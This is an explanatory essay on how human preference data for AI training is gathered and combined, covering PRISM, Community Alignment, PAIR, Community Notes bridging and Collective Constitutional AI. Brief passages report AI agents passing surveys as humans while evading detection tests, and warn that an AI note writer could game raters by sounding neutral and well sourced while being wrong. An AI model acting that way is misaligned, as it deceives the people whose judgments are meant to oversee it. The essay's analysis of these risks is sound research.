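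Most participants then had six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model. Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to write no more than 50 words, so that long answers wouldn't have the advantage they have on Chatbot Arena. Unlike OpenAI's early contractors, the participants had no guidelines on what made an answer good.

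The data set has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, each linked to the rater's survey. In the few cases where someone scored the same answer to the same prompt twice, the scores typically differed by one point, so the large inconsistencies described earlier were exceptions.

### Who picks the best model

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Among American participants, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower than it did overall. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, because the team included regions with as few as 20 people and gave no margins of error for them. Even random groups of 100 participants often disagreed about the order of the middle-ranking models.

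Ratings also depended on the topic. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in those where participants could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite. OpenAI's GPT models ranked much lower than on Chatbot Arena, where more of the questions are about programming. Refusals lowered an answer's score by about nine points.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group chooses one model for everybody. They drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the American sample. For each group, they picked the model with the highest average rating and checked how much the whole sample liked it. They also drew groups of 100 made up only of men, only of white people, or only of people aged 45 and over.

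Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the whole sample liked less. All-male groups made worse choices for everyone else, and for the sample as a whole, than mixed groups of the same size. All-white groups seemed to make better choices for the whole sample than mixed groups, presumably because white people were the majority and a group drawn only from them picked the majority's favourite more reliably. But their choices seemed worse for people who weren't white, which a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have missed.

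The simulation can't show whether the groups had different tastes or just talked about different things. It also involved choosing among existing models rather than training a new one, and the "population" was only a few hundred people.

Even the model that Americans chose most often won only 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to be best for everyone, which is probably true, but this figure is weak evidence for it. With four answers on the screen, a model no better than its rivals would win about 25% of the time, so 45% is a large lead. Losing a round also doesn't mean that the person would rather use a different model, because someone who prefers one model overall may still like another's answer to a particular question.

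### The gaps in PRISM's sample

PRISM's participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and 99% of the data is in English. They were all people who do paid online tasks. The top-scoring model stayed in the conversation, so some participants may have given a model a high score because its offensiveness made it more fun to talk to.

The regional labels also hide large gaps. For example, 94% of the participants from the Middle East (47 people) were from Israel. Very few people from other Middle Eastern or Muslim countries took part, even though the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians was a major topic in the conversations.

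### When the candidate answers are all alike

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots' answers vary enough for raters' choices to show what different people want.

For the Community Alignment study, the polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education, region and, in the United States, race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose the best of four answers to each. One was a standard answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers had selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced between them.

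Most of the requests tested one of two contrasts that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first is between reason and social change (secular) and religion and tradition (traditional). The second is between personal autonomy, which the survey's researchers call self-expression, and economic and physical security, which they call survival. Each person's score on the first contrast was the average of their choices, with a secular choice counting as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0. The second was scored the same way, with 1 for self-expression.

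In every country, people's scores centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in all directions. The team then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge which values their answers expressed. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, and only 41% of people had scores within the models' range. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some gave more traditional answers.

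The 41% is a rough figure. Each person's score on a contrast was based on about seven choices, if the requests were evenly divided between the two contrasts. Someone who picked at random would typically score about 0.15 from the middle, so part of the variation among people is chance. The main analysis also left out every case in which someone chose the standard Llama answer, which removed some votes for the kind of answer chatbots usually give. This exclusion could explain part of the gap between people and models, but probably not why almost every model leaned the same way.

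This similarity limits what a developer can learn from raters. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One rater would prefer an answer that draws on the person's faith, and another would prefer a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, the first rater has to choose for some other reason, such as warmth or length, and the choice will reflect that reason instead of the preference for a religious answer.

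When Zhang and colleagues generated four answers separately, which is the usual method, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer. In the other 85%, a rater who wanted a traditional answer could not choose one. Recruiting more religious raters, or matching the raters perfectly to the population, would not change that.

### Asking for varied answers

To fix this, the team asks a model for four answers at once and tells it that the answers should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set.

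| How the model produced four answers | Sets with a traditional answer | Sets with a survival answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 15% | 30% |
| Together, with an instruction to vary them | 60% | 53% |

The instruction didn't name any of the four values, so the models could already write such answers but rarely did so by default. Making their word choices more random did not reliably help.

To test whether varied answers improve training, the team used the opening prompts from PRISM with three sets of candidate answers. The first came from Llama 3.3 in the usual way, the second was PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third came from Llama 3.3 with the new instruction. GPT-4o then simulated a rater with one fixed preference, such as always choosing the more traditional answer. The team trained Llama models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of the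 untrained models.

With the first two sets, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing about the preference. With the varied answers, they won roughly 70–90% of the time. One model told to vary its answers therefore produced much more useful training data than 21 models that weren't.

GPT-4o, rather than people, made the choices in this test and judged the results. It had agreed with the researchers' own labels in 86% of comparisons on the first contrast and 78% on the second. The three sets can still be compared because the same judge assessed them all, but real raters are less consistent, so a model would probably learn less from them. The method also misses any views that a language model doesn't write when asked for diversity. Even with that instruction, 40% of the sets had no traditional answer.

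Zhang and colleagues then used this method to build Community Alignment. The raters were 3,603 workers from a data-labelling company, not the people YouGov had surveyed. In the first round of each conversation, they chose among three deliberately varied answers and one standard one.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Sets of answers judged | 27,172 | 233,319 |
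| Not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |
| Raters in demographically balanced subsets | 473, in two countries | 2,215, in five countries |
| Hourly pay | £9 | $28–90 |

At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. For 44% of choices, the raters also explained their reasons. But the balanced subsets match the population only on age, gender and ethnicity. Unlike the YouGov survey, they don't match it on education.

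### PAIR: repeating the labels of missing groups

Developers who already have an unbalanced set of labels can try to correct it without recruiting more raters. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes duplicating labels from underrepresented groups.

The method starts with ordinary survey weights, each of which is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the raters. Suppose half the population belongs to group A and half to group B, but six of an item's nine raters are from A and three from B. The weights are 0.5 ÷ 0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5 ÷ 0.333 = 1.5 for B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so each label from A appears once and each label from B appears twice, which gives the item six labels from each group.

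Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on the 3,000 tweets from the labelling experiment described earlier. They simulated two kinds of raters, one 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than average to call a tweet offensive and the other 5 to 30 points more likely. They trained a small text classifier separately on balanced labels, two unbalanced sets and a set corrected with PAIR. They then compared each classifier's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive with the share of the original raters who had called it offensive.

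The classifiers trained on unbalanced labels gave less accurate probabilities, and the error grew as the two kinds of raters disagreed more. The classifier trained with PAIR was about as accurate as the one trained on balanced labels. But all four were about equally good at deciding whether a tweet was offensive.

These results are compatible because an estimated probability can be wrong without changing the majority verdict. If groups A and B are equally large, and 50% of A raters and 90% of B raters call a tweet offensive, the correct figure for the population is 70%. With twice as many A raters as B raters, the figure falls to 63%, but the majority still calls the tweet offensive. The error would matter more in RLHF, which trains on the size of the gap between two answers' scores rather than on a verdict. If the same percentages came from comparisons between two answers, the gap between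 their Bradley–Terry scores would shrink from 0.85 to 0.55.

PAIR did not help with hate speech, perhaps because raters rarely applied that label. But it showed signs of helping when the team used only tweets on which raters were closely divided.

The simulation also made PAIR's main assumption true: because the team had removed B raters at random, the missing ones had the same opinions as those who remained. This may not hold in practice, as with weighting in the vaccine surveys. If a developer used PAIR to give the Middle East its proper share of PRISM's ratings, nearly all the copies would be of Israelis' ratings.

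Copying doesn't add information either. In the example above, the three B raters' mistakes count twice. By the standard formula for unequal weights, the 12 labels carry about as much information as eight equally weighted ones. The developer also needs to know which traits affect the labels, and has to trust what raters report about themselves.

### Pay and the people it attracts

A panel's pay may affect who joins it. The researcher Jessica Dai notes in her blog post *Who is the public?* (2026) that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states but can be a significant sum in other countries. Participants in a workshop on public feedback about AI that Dai ran in August 2026 were unsure how this affects who takes part.

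PRISM's £9 was close to that rate, while Community Alignment paid several times as much and varied the amount by country and education. Neither team tested whether different pay would have attracted people with different preferences. A study could recruit the right mix of ages and ethnic groups at either rate and still miss most people who are too busy or earn too much to take part.

### AI agents posing as people

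Some panel members may be AI agents. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completed surveys with coherent, plausible answers and evaded his tests for detecting AI. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human.

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argued that Westwood had overstated the danger, because completing one survey is easier than keeping up an account on a site such as Prolific, which tracks members' identities, devices and behaviour over time. The objection is reasonable, although one member of the team works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

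Zhang, Walatka and colleagues provided better evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (October 2026). They gave a set of tests for detecting AI agents to 211 people in person, then used the five most effective tests on seven online platforms. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one. The rate was 6% on Prolific, which PRISM and HUMAINE used, and 41% in a sample of 100 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic had found many of its early raters.

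Some who failed may have been people who typed or pasted in unusual ways. The rates also describe the platforms in 2026, so they are weak evidence about the data Anthropic had collected by 2022 or the PRISM data from 2023. One agent, built with full knowledge of the tests, was never caught, but running it cost $6.23 per survey, and each survey paid only $1.

Even a small number of agents could distort preference data if they all favoured the same answer, because their shared preference would look like public opinion. Suppose human raters are evenly divided between answers A and B, and every agent picks A. A gets 53% of the votes if 6% of the raters are agents, and 71% if 41% are.

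People who ask a chatbot for help are harder to detect than agents that work alone. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though that doesn't prove they used AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, another study found that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 answers from 12 survey companies were likely not written by a person, but flagged around 16% at a thirteenth company. Prolific funded that study and built its detection tool. The results vary so much between companies that a developer should test its own panel rather than rely on an average.

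### Which public should the raters represent?

A developer can't judge whether a panel is representative without deciding whom it should represent. In the talk *High Quality Training Data for AI Models*, Eckman (2025) listed the choice of population as an open question for methods like PAIR. Dai asks the same question about public feedback in general and considers three answers: the people who use a system, the people who take part in studies or polls, and anyone who wants to report a problem.

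The choice of population can change the result. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's users prefer answer A, but only 40% of other people do, and a quarter of the population uses the chatbot. A has majority support among users but only 47.5% support in the whole population. PAIR could match the data to either group, and the calculation would be equally correct.

A panel of users makes sense for many everyday questions, such as how long a recipe should be, because the answers hardly affect anyone else. It makes less sense when an answer is about people who aren't in the conversation. Dai points to a similar division in opinions about AI itself. In polls presented at her workshop, AI experts and Claude users were mostly positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was mostly negative. AI may also strongly affect people who live near a planned data centre, even if they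 never use a chatbot.

A model can match the preferences of a whole population without matching those of the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two equally large groups, in which 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that reversed the two groups' preferences would still match the overall figure of 50%. They argue that researchers should always state whose preferences they are trying to match, and separately check each group they claim to represent.

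### The case for an imperfect panel

Supporters of these data sets don't claim that their raters perfectly represent the world. Kirk and colleagues describe PRISM's biases at length, and argue that linking ratings to the people who gave them lets others find out how the sample affected the results. For example, anyone can discover that almost all of PRISM's Middle Eastern participants are Israeli, or that an all-white group would choose a worse model for everyone else. Nobody can run these checks on Chatbot Arena's public votes or a company's thumbs-up data without knowing who gave them.

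Dai advises against reading much into any digit of a poll result after the first, but thinks polls are useful for rough judgments, particularly for showing that experts have misjudged public opinion. By that standard, PRISM can show that refusals annoy many people, but not which of two similar models Africans prefer.

This defence is convincing as long as developers don't treat a description of the raters as proof that they are representative. The Household Pulse survey also described its respondents, but its vaccine estimates were far too high.

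## Community Notes: rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree

Even a perfectly representative panel will include people who disagree, so the rule for combining their views determines what a system learns from them. Ordinary preference learning rewards whatever does best on average. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, instead uses bridging, which rewards notes that appeal to people who usually disagree.

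### What ordinary training does with a divided public

Suppose 100 raters compare three chatbot answers. Sixty of them prefer A to B and B to C. The other forty prefer B to C and C to A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both B and C, but B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three results, and the scores that fit best overall put B 0.31 above A. That gap implies that B would beat A 58% of the time, but B actually loses to A by 60 to 40.

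If the raters had never seen C, A would lead B by 0.41. In the idealised training run described earlier, with β = 10, a model that starts by giving each answer equally often ends up giving B 95% of the time if C was among the options, and A 98% of the time if it wasn't. Choosing B is defensible, since every rater ranks it first or second and forty rank A last. But the developer decides whether C appears, and no rater's opinion of A and B depends on C.

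Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this holds generally. If raters compare every pair equally often and the data are unlimited, Bradley–Terry scores rank items in the same order as their Borda counts, or average win rates.

Training on Bradley–Terry scores therefore shares the Borda count's weaknesses, including that raters can gain by lying. If the sixty who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A wins with 60%.

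The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These wealthier customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, while a minority lose information that they need to afford college. No other way of processing the votes can reliably prevent this because, as the team proves, comparisons alone don't always contain enough information to rank answers by their average benefit.

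They propose that a reward model should at least show where opinion is divided, by predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A developer can then train on the low end of the range, which penalises divisive answers. They tested this on Anthropic's early data, which mixes judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25% of the time. Using the low end of the range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

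### How much satisfaction the votes can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how bad the results can get. It assumes that each answer has a value between 0 and 1 for each user. Distortion is the best average value a system could deliver divided by the average it does deliver, so a distortion of 2 means that users get half the value they could have had. Users choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by k. The larger k is, the more reliably users choose the better answer for them.

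Suppose k is 5 and there are 1,000 users. For 48 of them, answer A is worth 1 and answer B nothing. For the other 952, B is worth 0.02 and A nothing. The 48 choose A 99.3% of the time, and the 952 choose B 52.5% of the time, so the votes split evenly. Yet A has an average value of 0.048 and B only 0.019. The 48 care fifty times as much as the others, but they can't choose A more than 100% of the time, so the votes don't reflect most of that difference.

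Examples like this set a limit on every method that gets one comparison from each user. With enough possible answers, none can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

The Borda count, which matches RLHF when nothing keeps the model close to its starting point, guarantees only that distortion won't exceed the square of this number.

| k | How often users pick a perfect answer over a worthless one | Best guarantee of any method | Borda count's upper limit |
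|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With the usual drift penalty, RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with k. These figures describe cases built to be as difficult as possible, so they don't measure how much value real training loses. Gölz and colleagues also point out that Chatbot Arena fits the same kind of scores, so its top model could in principle be much less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one.

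An alternative called Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee for the average user, but it can still leave a large group badly served. It looks for the mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. In the example with three answers, it would always choose A, which beats both B and C, even though forty raters like A least.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups. Its method gives users different answers depending on which groups they belong to, and it works even when the groups overlap. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The method could suit a chatbot that knows something about each user. But Community Notes shows the same fact-check to everyone who reads a public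 post, so the note has to work for all of them.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), the pilot displayed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings, regardless of the raters' past behavior. The larger or more active side could therefore get its notes displayed.

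The current system predicts each rating, with helpful counting as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom work on Community Notes at X, give the core formula in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*:

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The first term, μ, reflects how readily people in general rate notes as helpful. The rater intercept reflects how generous each rater is, so a "helpful" from someone who approves of nearly everything counts for little. The rater's factor and the note's factor represent viewpoint. The formula predicts a higher rating when the two factors have the same sign and a lower one when their signs differ.

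The algorithm uses no data on the raters' politics. It computes the numbers that best fit all the ratings, and people who tend to agree end up with similar factors. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that, in practice, negative factors correspond closely to left-leaning rating patterns and positive factors to right-leaning ones.

The note intercept is whatever approval remains after the other terms have explained as much as they can. Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and left-leaning and right-leaning raters have factors of −1 and +1. Two notes get these ratings, all of them either helpful or not helpful:

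| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | 300, of whom 95% approve | 50, of whom 92% approve |
| Right-leaning raters | 20, of whom 15% approve | 50, of whom 92% approve |
| Total "helpful" ratings | 288 | 92 |
| Note factor | −0.40 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.05 | 0.42 |

Under the pilot's rule, Note 1 would win easily. Under the formula, its factor accounts for its popularity on the left, so its intercept is close to zero. Another thousand left-leaning raters with the same opinion wouldn't change that, because the intercept depends on how each side rates the note, not on how many raters each side has. A note needs an intercept of about 0.40 to appear publicly, so X would display only Note 2.

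A note also needs enough ratings, because the algorithm pulls every note's intercept towards zero, and this affects notes with few ratings most. If the pull were as strong as five neutral ratings, a note that everyone rated 0.5 above expectations would have an intercept of 0.25 after five ratings, 0.40 after twenty and 0.45 after fifty.

The formula can balance the two sides, but it doesn't correct for raters who are atypical of their side. Right-leaning raters who seek out a note criticising a right-wing politician may be unusually critical of that politician. The Community Notes documentation describes a check that uses ratings from randomly sampled raters. If a note scores well with people who found it themselves but badly with the random sample, its apparent broad appeal probably came from self-selection. The sample is still drawn from volunteers, and some of them will ignore the request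 to rate. X publishes the algorithm and the data, so outsiders can examine the results more closely than they can with ChatGPT's thumbs ratings.

### Turning the verdicts into a reward

Li and colleagues proposed using these ratings to train language models to write notes, a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback (RLCF). First, a reward model learns to predict how different types of rater would judge a new note. The bridging formula then combines the predicted ratings into an expected note intercept, and the language model learns to write notes that score higher on it.

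This can reverse the ranking an ordinary reward model would produce. Suppose 80% of the raters lean left. They give the first of two drafts an average rating of 1.0 and the second 0.8, while right-leaning raters give them 0.5 and 0.8. The first draft has the higher overall average, 0.9 against 0.8. But with μ at 0.5, its intercept would be 0.25 and the second draft's 0.30, so RLCF would give the second a higher reward.

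Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only to maximise this score could settle on one bland style that offends nobody, or learn to sound neutral and well sourced while being wrong. They suggest also rewarding notes that try new styles or kinds of research. That would help with blandness but not with false claims.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name RLCF more loosely, for training on citations of scientific papers. Citations also come from a community, but they measure popularity, and a paper can get many of them from a single school of thought.

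### What X has built

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes. Only people rate the notes, and AI notes must pass the same scoring as human ones. A developer's daily quota depends on its hit rate. This is the number of its notes judged helpful minus the number judged not helpful, divided by the number that have received enough ratings to count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Even a developer that never trains on the ratings therefore has a strong incentive to write notes that raters approve of.

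The operator of Community Notes runs the largest AI writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. One model picks posts that are likely to end up with a helpful note. Two versions of the Grok language model, one of them trained on Community Notes data, then research the post and write up to three drafts each. Another model chooses the most promising draft from each version, a technique called best-of-N sampling, and further models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed.

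It is less clear whether the special version of Grok was trained with RLCF as proposed. Miller and colleagues write only that its training uses "inputs about what people previously found helpful". They don't say whether the reward was a predicted note intercept, a record of which notes succeeded, or something else.

In four weeks of June 2026, this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings. Part of that efficiency comes from deleting notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but a note that starts badly never reaches the raters who might have liked it.

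AI notes seem mostly to supplement human ones. Of the posts that had a helpful note, 42% had no notes proposed by humans and 30% had none proposed by AI. By September 2026, the daily number of helpful notes was 86% higher than just before AI writers arrived. These are the operator's own figures, and the increase may also have other causes.

### Testing AI notes on real posts

Li and Bakker, who had helped to propose RLCF, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X, drafted notes and filtered them for quality. Li and Bakker describe it as a pipeline of searches and prompts, so the experiment tests whether AI can write notes that appeal to both sides, but not whether RLCF works. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. The team compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

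Human notes reached helpful status more often than AI notes (18.0% compared with 13.1%), but they had an advantage. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes also had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes, and the algorithm holds down the scores of notes with few ratings.

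Individual ratings favoured the AI notes. Politically neutral raters scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. When the team divided raters into three groups, the advantage was about as large on the left but only about 0.01 on the right. The AI notes did at least as well as human notes with every group, although the team's main model implies that human notes did better among the most right-leaning raters.

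To remove the effect of timing, the team also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. Slightly more AI notes reached helpful status, but that difference could be due to chance.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison of AI and human notes, from across X, and found the AI notes well ahead.

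| | AI notes judged helpful | Human notes judged helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, one AI writer and human notes on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| De and colleagues, notes from February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The human figure probably differs so much between the two rows because the notes were on different posts. The first row covers posts that many users had flagged, while the second includes human notes on obscure posts that few people rated. AI writers also choose posts where a note seems likely to succeed, and their quotas shrink if they choose badly. The second row therefore reflects the choice of posts as well as how well the notes are written.

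*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a seven-month evaluation by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, reports that volunteers supplied 304 ratings for every successful AI note and 908 for every successful human one. These figures are useful when volunteers' time is scarce, but they have the same problem.

### Letting people revise AI drafts

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May, covering 10,600 posts. Grok adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised a note's sources but only 1% of those that expressed a value judgment.

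The final versions scored significantly higher than the first drafts. Some of that improvement may be chance, because X is more likely to revise notes that score badly, and an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one. The raters also changed between versions, with only 41% of those who rated a first version returning to rate the second.

Despite the revisions, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status. The main reason may be a lack of raters, since the median collaborative note had five, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. Their raters were also more politically polarised. Collaborative notes may also have been written on posts that were harder to check or that interested fewer people, since 76.5% of those posts had no other kind of note. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that human suggestions make AI notes worse.

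### Notes that never get a verdict

Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* found that the vast majority of almost two million notes had never been displayed, and attributed this to the need for opposing sides to agree. *The trust consensus paradox*, by ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, found that accurate and well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished. Helpful notes that did appear took a median of more than 15 hours, by which time most people who would see the post had already seen it.

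Disagreement only partly explains why notes end up without a verdict. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of these notes had fewer than ten ratings, and a note in effect needs at least ten to be rated helpful. More raters might settle many of them, but not the ones on which the two sides disagree.

A missing verdict does limited harm on X, since readers just see the post without a note. In training, it can teach a model to avoid the subjects people disagree about most. Suppose an AI writer publishes 100 notes on disputed political claims, and 10 are rated helpful, 5 are rated not helpful and 85 get many ratings but no verdict. Its hit rate is 5%. If it writes about faked photographs instead, and 25 of 100 notes are rated helpful and 5 not helpful, its hit rate is 20% and it can publish 500 notes a day.

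SpaceXAI's system already selects posts in this way. In the largest feed of candidates, it discards 83% of posts before writing anything, including about a quarter of the feed's posts that later received a helpful note from a human. Most of the other discarded posts may not have needed a note, and skipping them saves volunteers' time. But a filter trained on past verdicts can't distinguish a post that needs no correction from one whose correction would divide the raters.

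Bridging is also harder to apply to a chatbot, which usually has to give some answer. Community Notes can show nothing if no note about abortion appeals to both sides. A chatbot trained on the same score would still learn to give the least divisive answer it could find, which might be a fair summary of both positions or a reply too vague to be useful.

### Agreement is not accuracy

A note can appeal to both sides and still be wrong, but the evidence on human-written notes is encouraging. A 2024 study cited by Miller and colleagues found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. People with opposing views have different reasons to look for mistakes, so an error that favors one side is likely to draw objections from the other.

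That protection doesn't cover errors that neither side notices. *Beyond the Crowd* (2026), a study of notes on health misinformation, concludes that raters often mistake fluent writing for factual accuracy. If left-leaning and right-leaning raters both make this mistake, the formula would count it as agreement. An AI writer trained on their ratings could learn to exploit this, much as a chatbot can learn to win votes with length and formatting.

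The 97% figure also predates AI writers, so it may not apply to notes optimised for approval. The tests of AI notes described above measured how raters responded, not whether the notes were true. SpaceXAI's system does check for some errors, for example by comparing the images in a post with screenshots of the sources. To find out whether training on approval makes notes less accurate, experts would need to check random samples of notes displayed before and after the training.

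### Divisions that the formula misses

The core formula gives each rater one factor, so it can represent only one main division of opinion. On X, that division is roughly between left and right. Suppose 80% of raters are under 40, and 90% of them find a note helpful, compared with 30% of older raters. If age is unrelated to politics, 78% of left-leaning raters and 78% of right-leaning raters will find the note helpful. It will appear to have broad agreement, although most older raters don't find it helpful.

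The same could happen with religion, nationality or expertise. American liberals and conservatives might both approve of a note about a local dispute in India that contains factual errors any local reader would notice. Adding more factors would let the formula represent more divisions, but estimating them would require more ratings, and most notes already have too few. A developer who uses bridging therefore has to check which disagreement the formula has found and whether it is the one that matters for the question.

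## Votes and surveys about values turned into training data

Community Notes volunteers judge one note at a time. Developers can also ask people what they value in general, or what rules an AI system should follow. A system can't train directly on a statement such as "AI should be respectful", so somebody has to decide which of two answers is more respectful. Three projects have tried to connect general values to particular answers. Anthropic had a model apply rules that members of the public voted for. OpenAI compared people's rankings of answers with its own written rules. Researchers at Cornell University had language models turn answers to a values survey into invented conversations.

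### Choosing the public's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They could not balance the sample by race because they depended on the survey company's demographic data.

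They also admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot studies without this filter had attracted more spam. They assumed the filter would do little harm because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest in AI than reading about it and discussing it, so the sample probably left out many people with little interest.

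Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing rules. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and proposals they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They rejected, for example, a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.

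To choose among the rest, software divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Like the Community Notes formula, this rewards agreement across groups. Suppose one group has 65% of the participants and the other 35%:

| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Score |
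|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 |
| Statement 2 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

Statement 1 would win an ordinary vote, but only Statement 2 would enter the constitution, Anthropic's name for its list of rules, because the lowest qualifying score was about 0.72. The cutoff fell there because the team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's standard constitution and accepted the public's highest-scoring statements until it had the same number. It matched the number partly because it expected training to work best with a constitution of familiar length.

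*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper comparing AI training with legal reasoning, describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring was stricter than majority rule, since a statement with 60% support in both groups would score only 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). But like the Community Notes formula, it protected only the groups that the software found.

### Editing the winning statements

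Participants often proposed nearly identical rules, so three researchers merged the duplicates, reducing ten statements about bias and objectivity to four. The team didn't want an idea to count more just because several people had submitted it independently. Even after merging, at least four of the final principles ask for truthful or accurate answers, so truthfulness still had more influence than an idea that appears once.

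The researchers then reworded each rule as an instruction for choosing between answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible, but the two sentences differ in meaning. Someone who wants a chatbot to be respectful may be satisfied with ordinary politeness, but the instruction always favours the more deferential of two polite answers.

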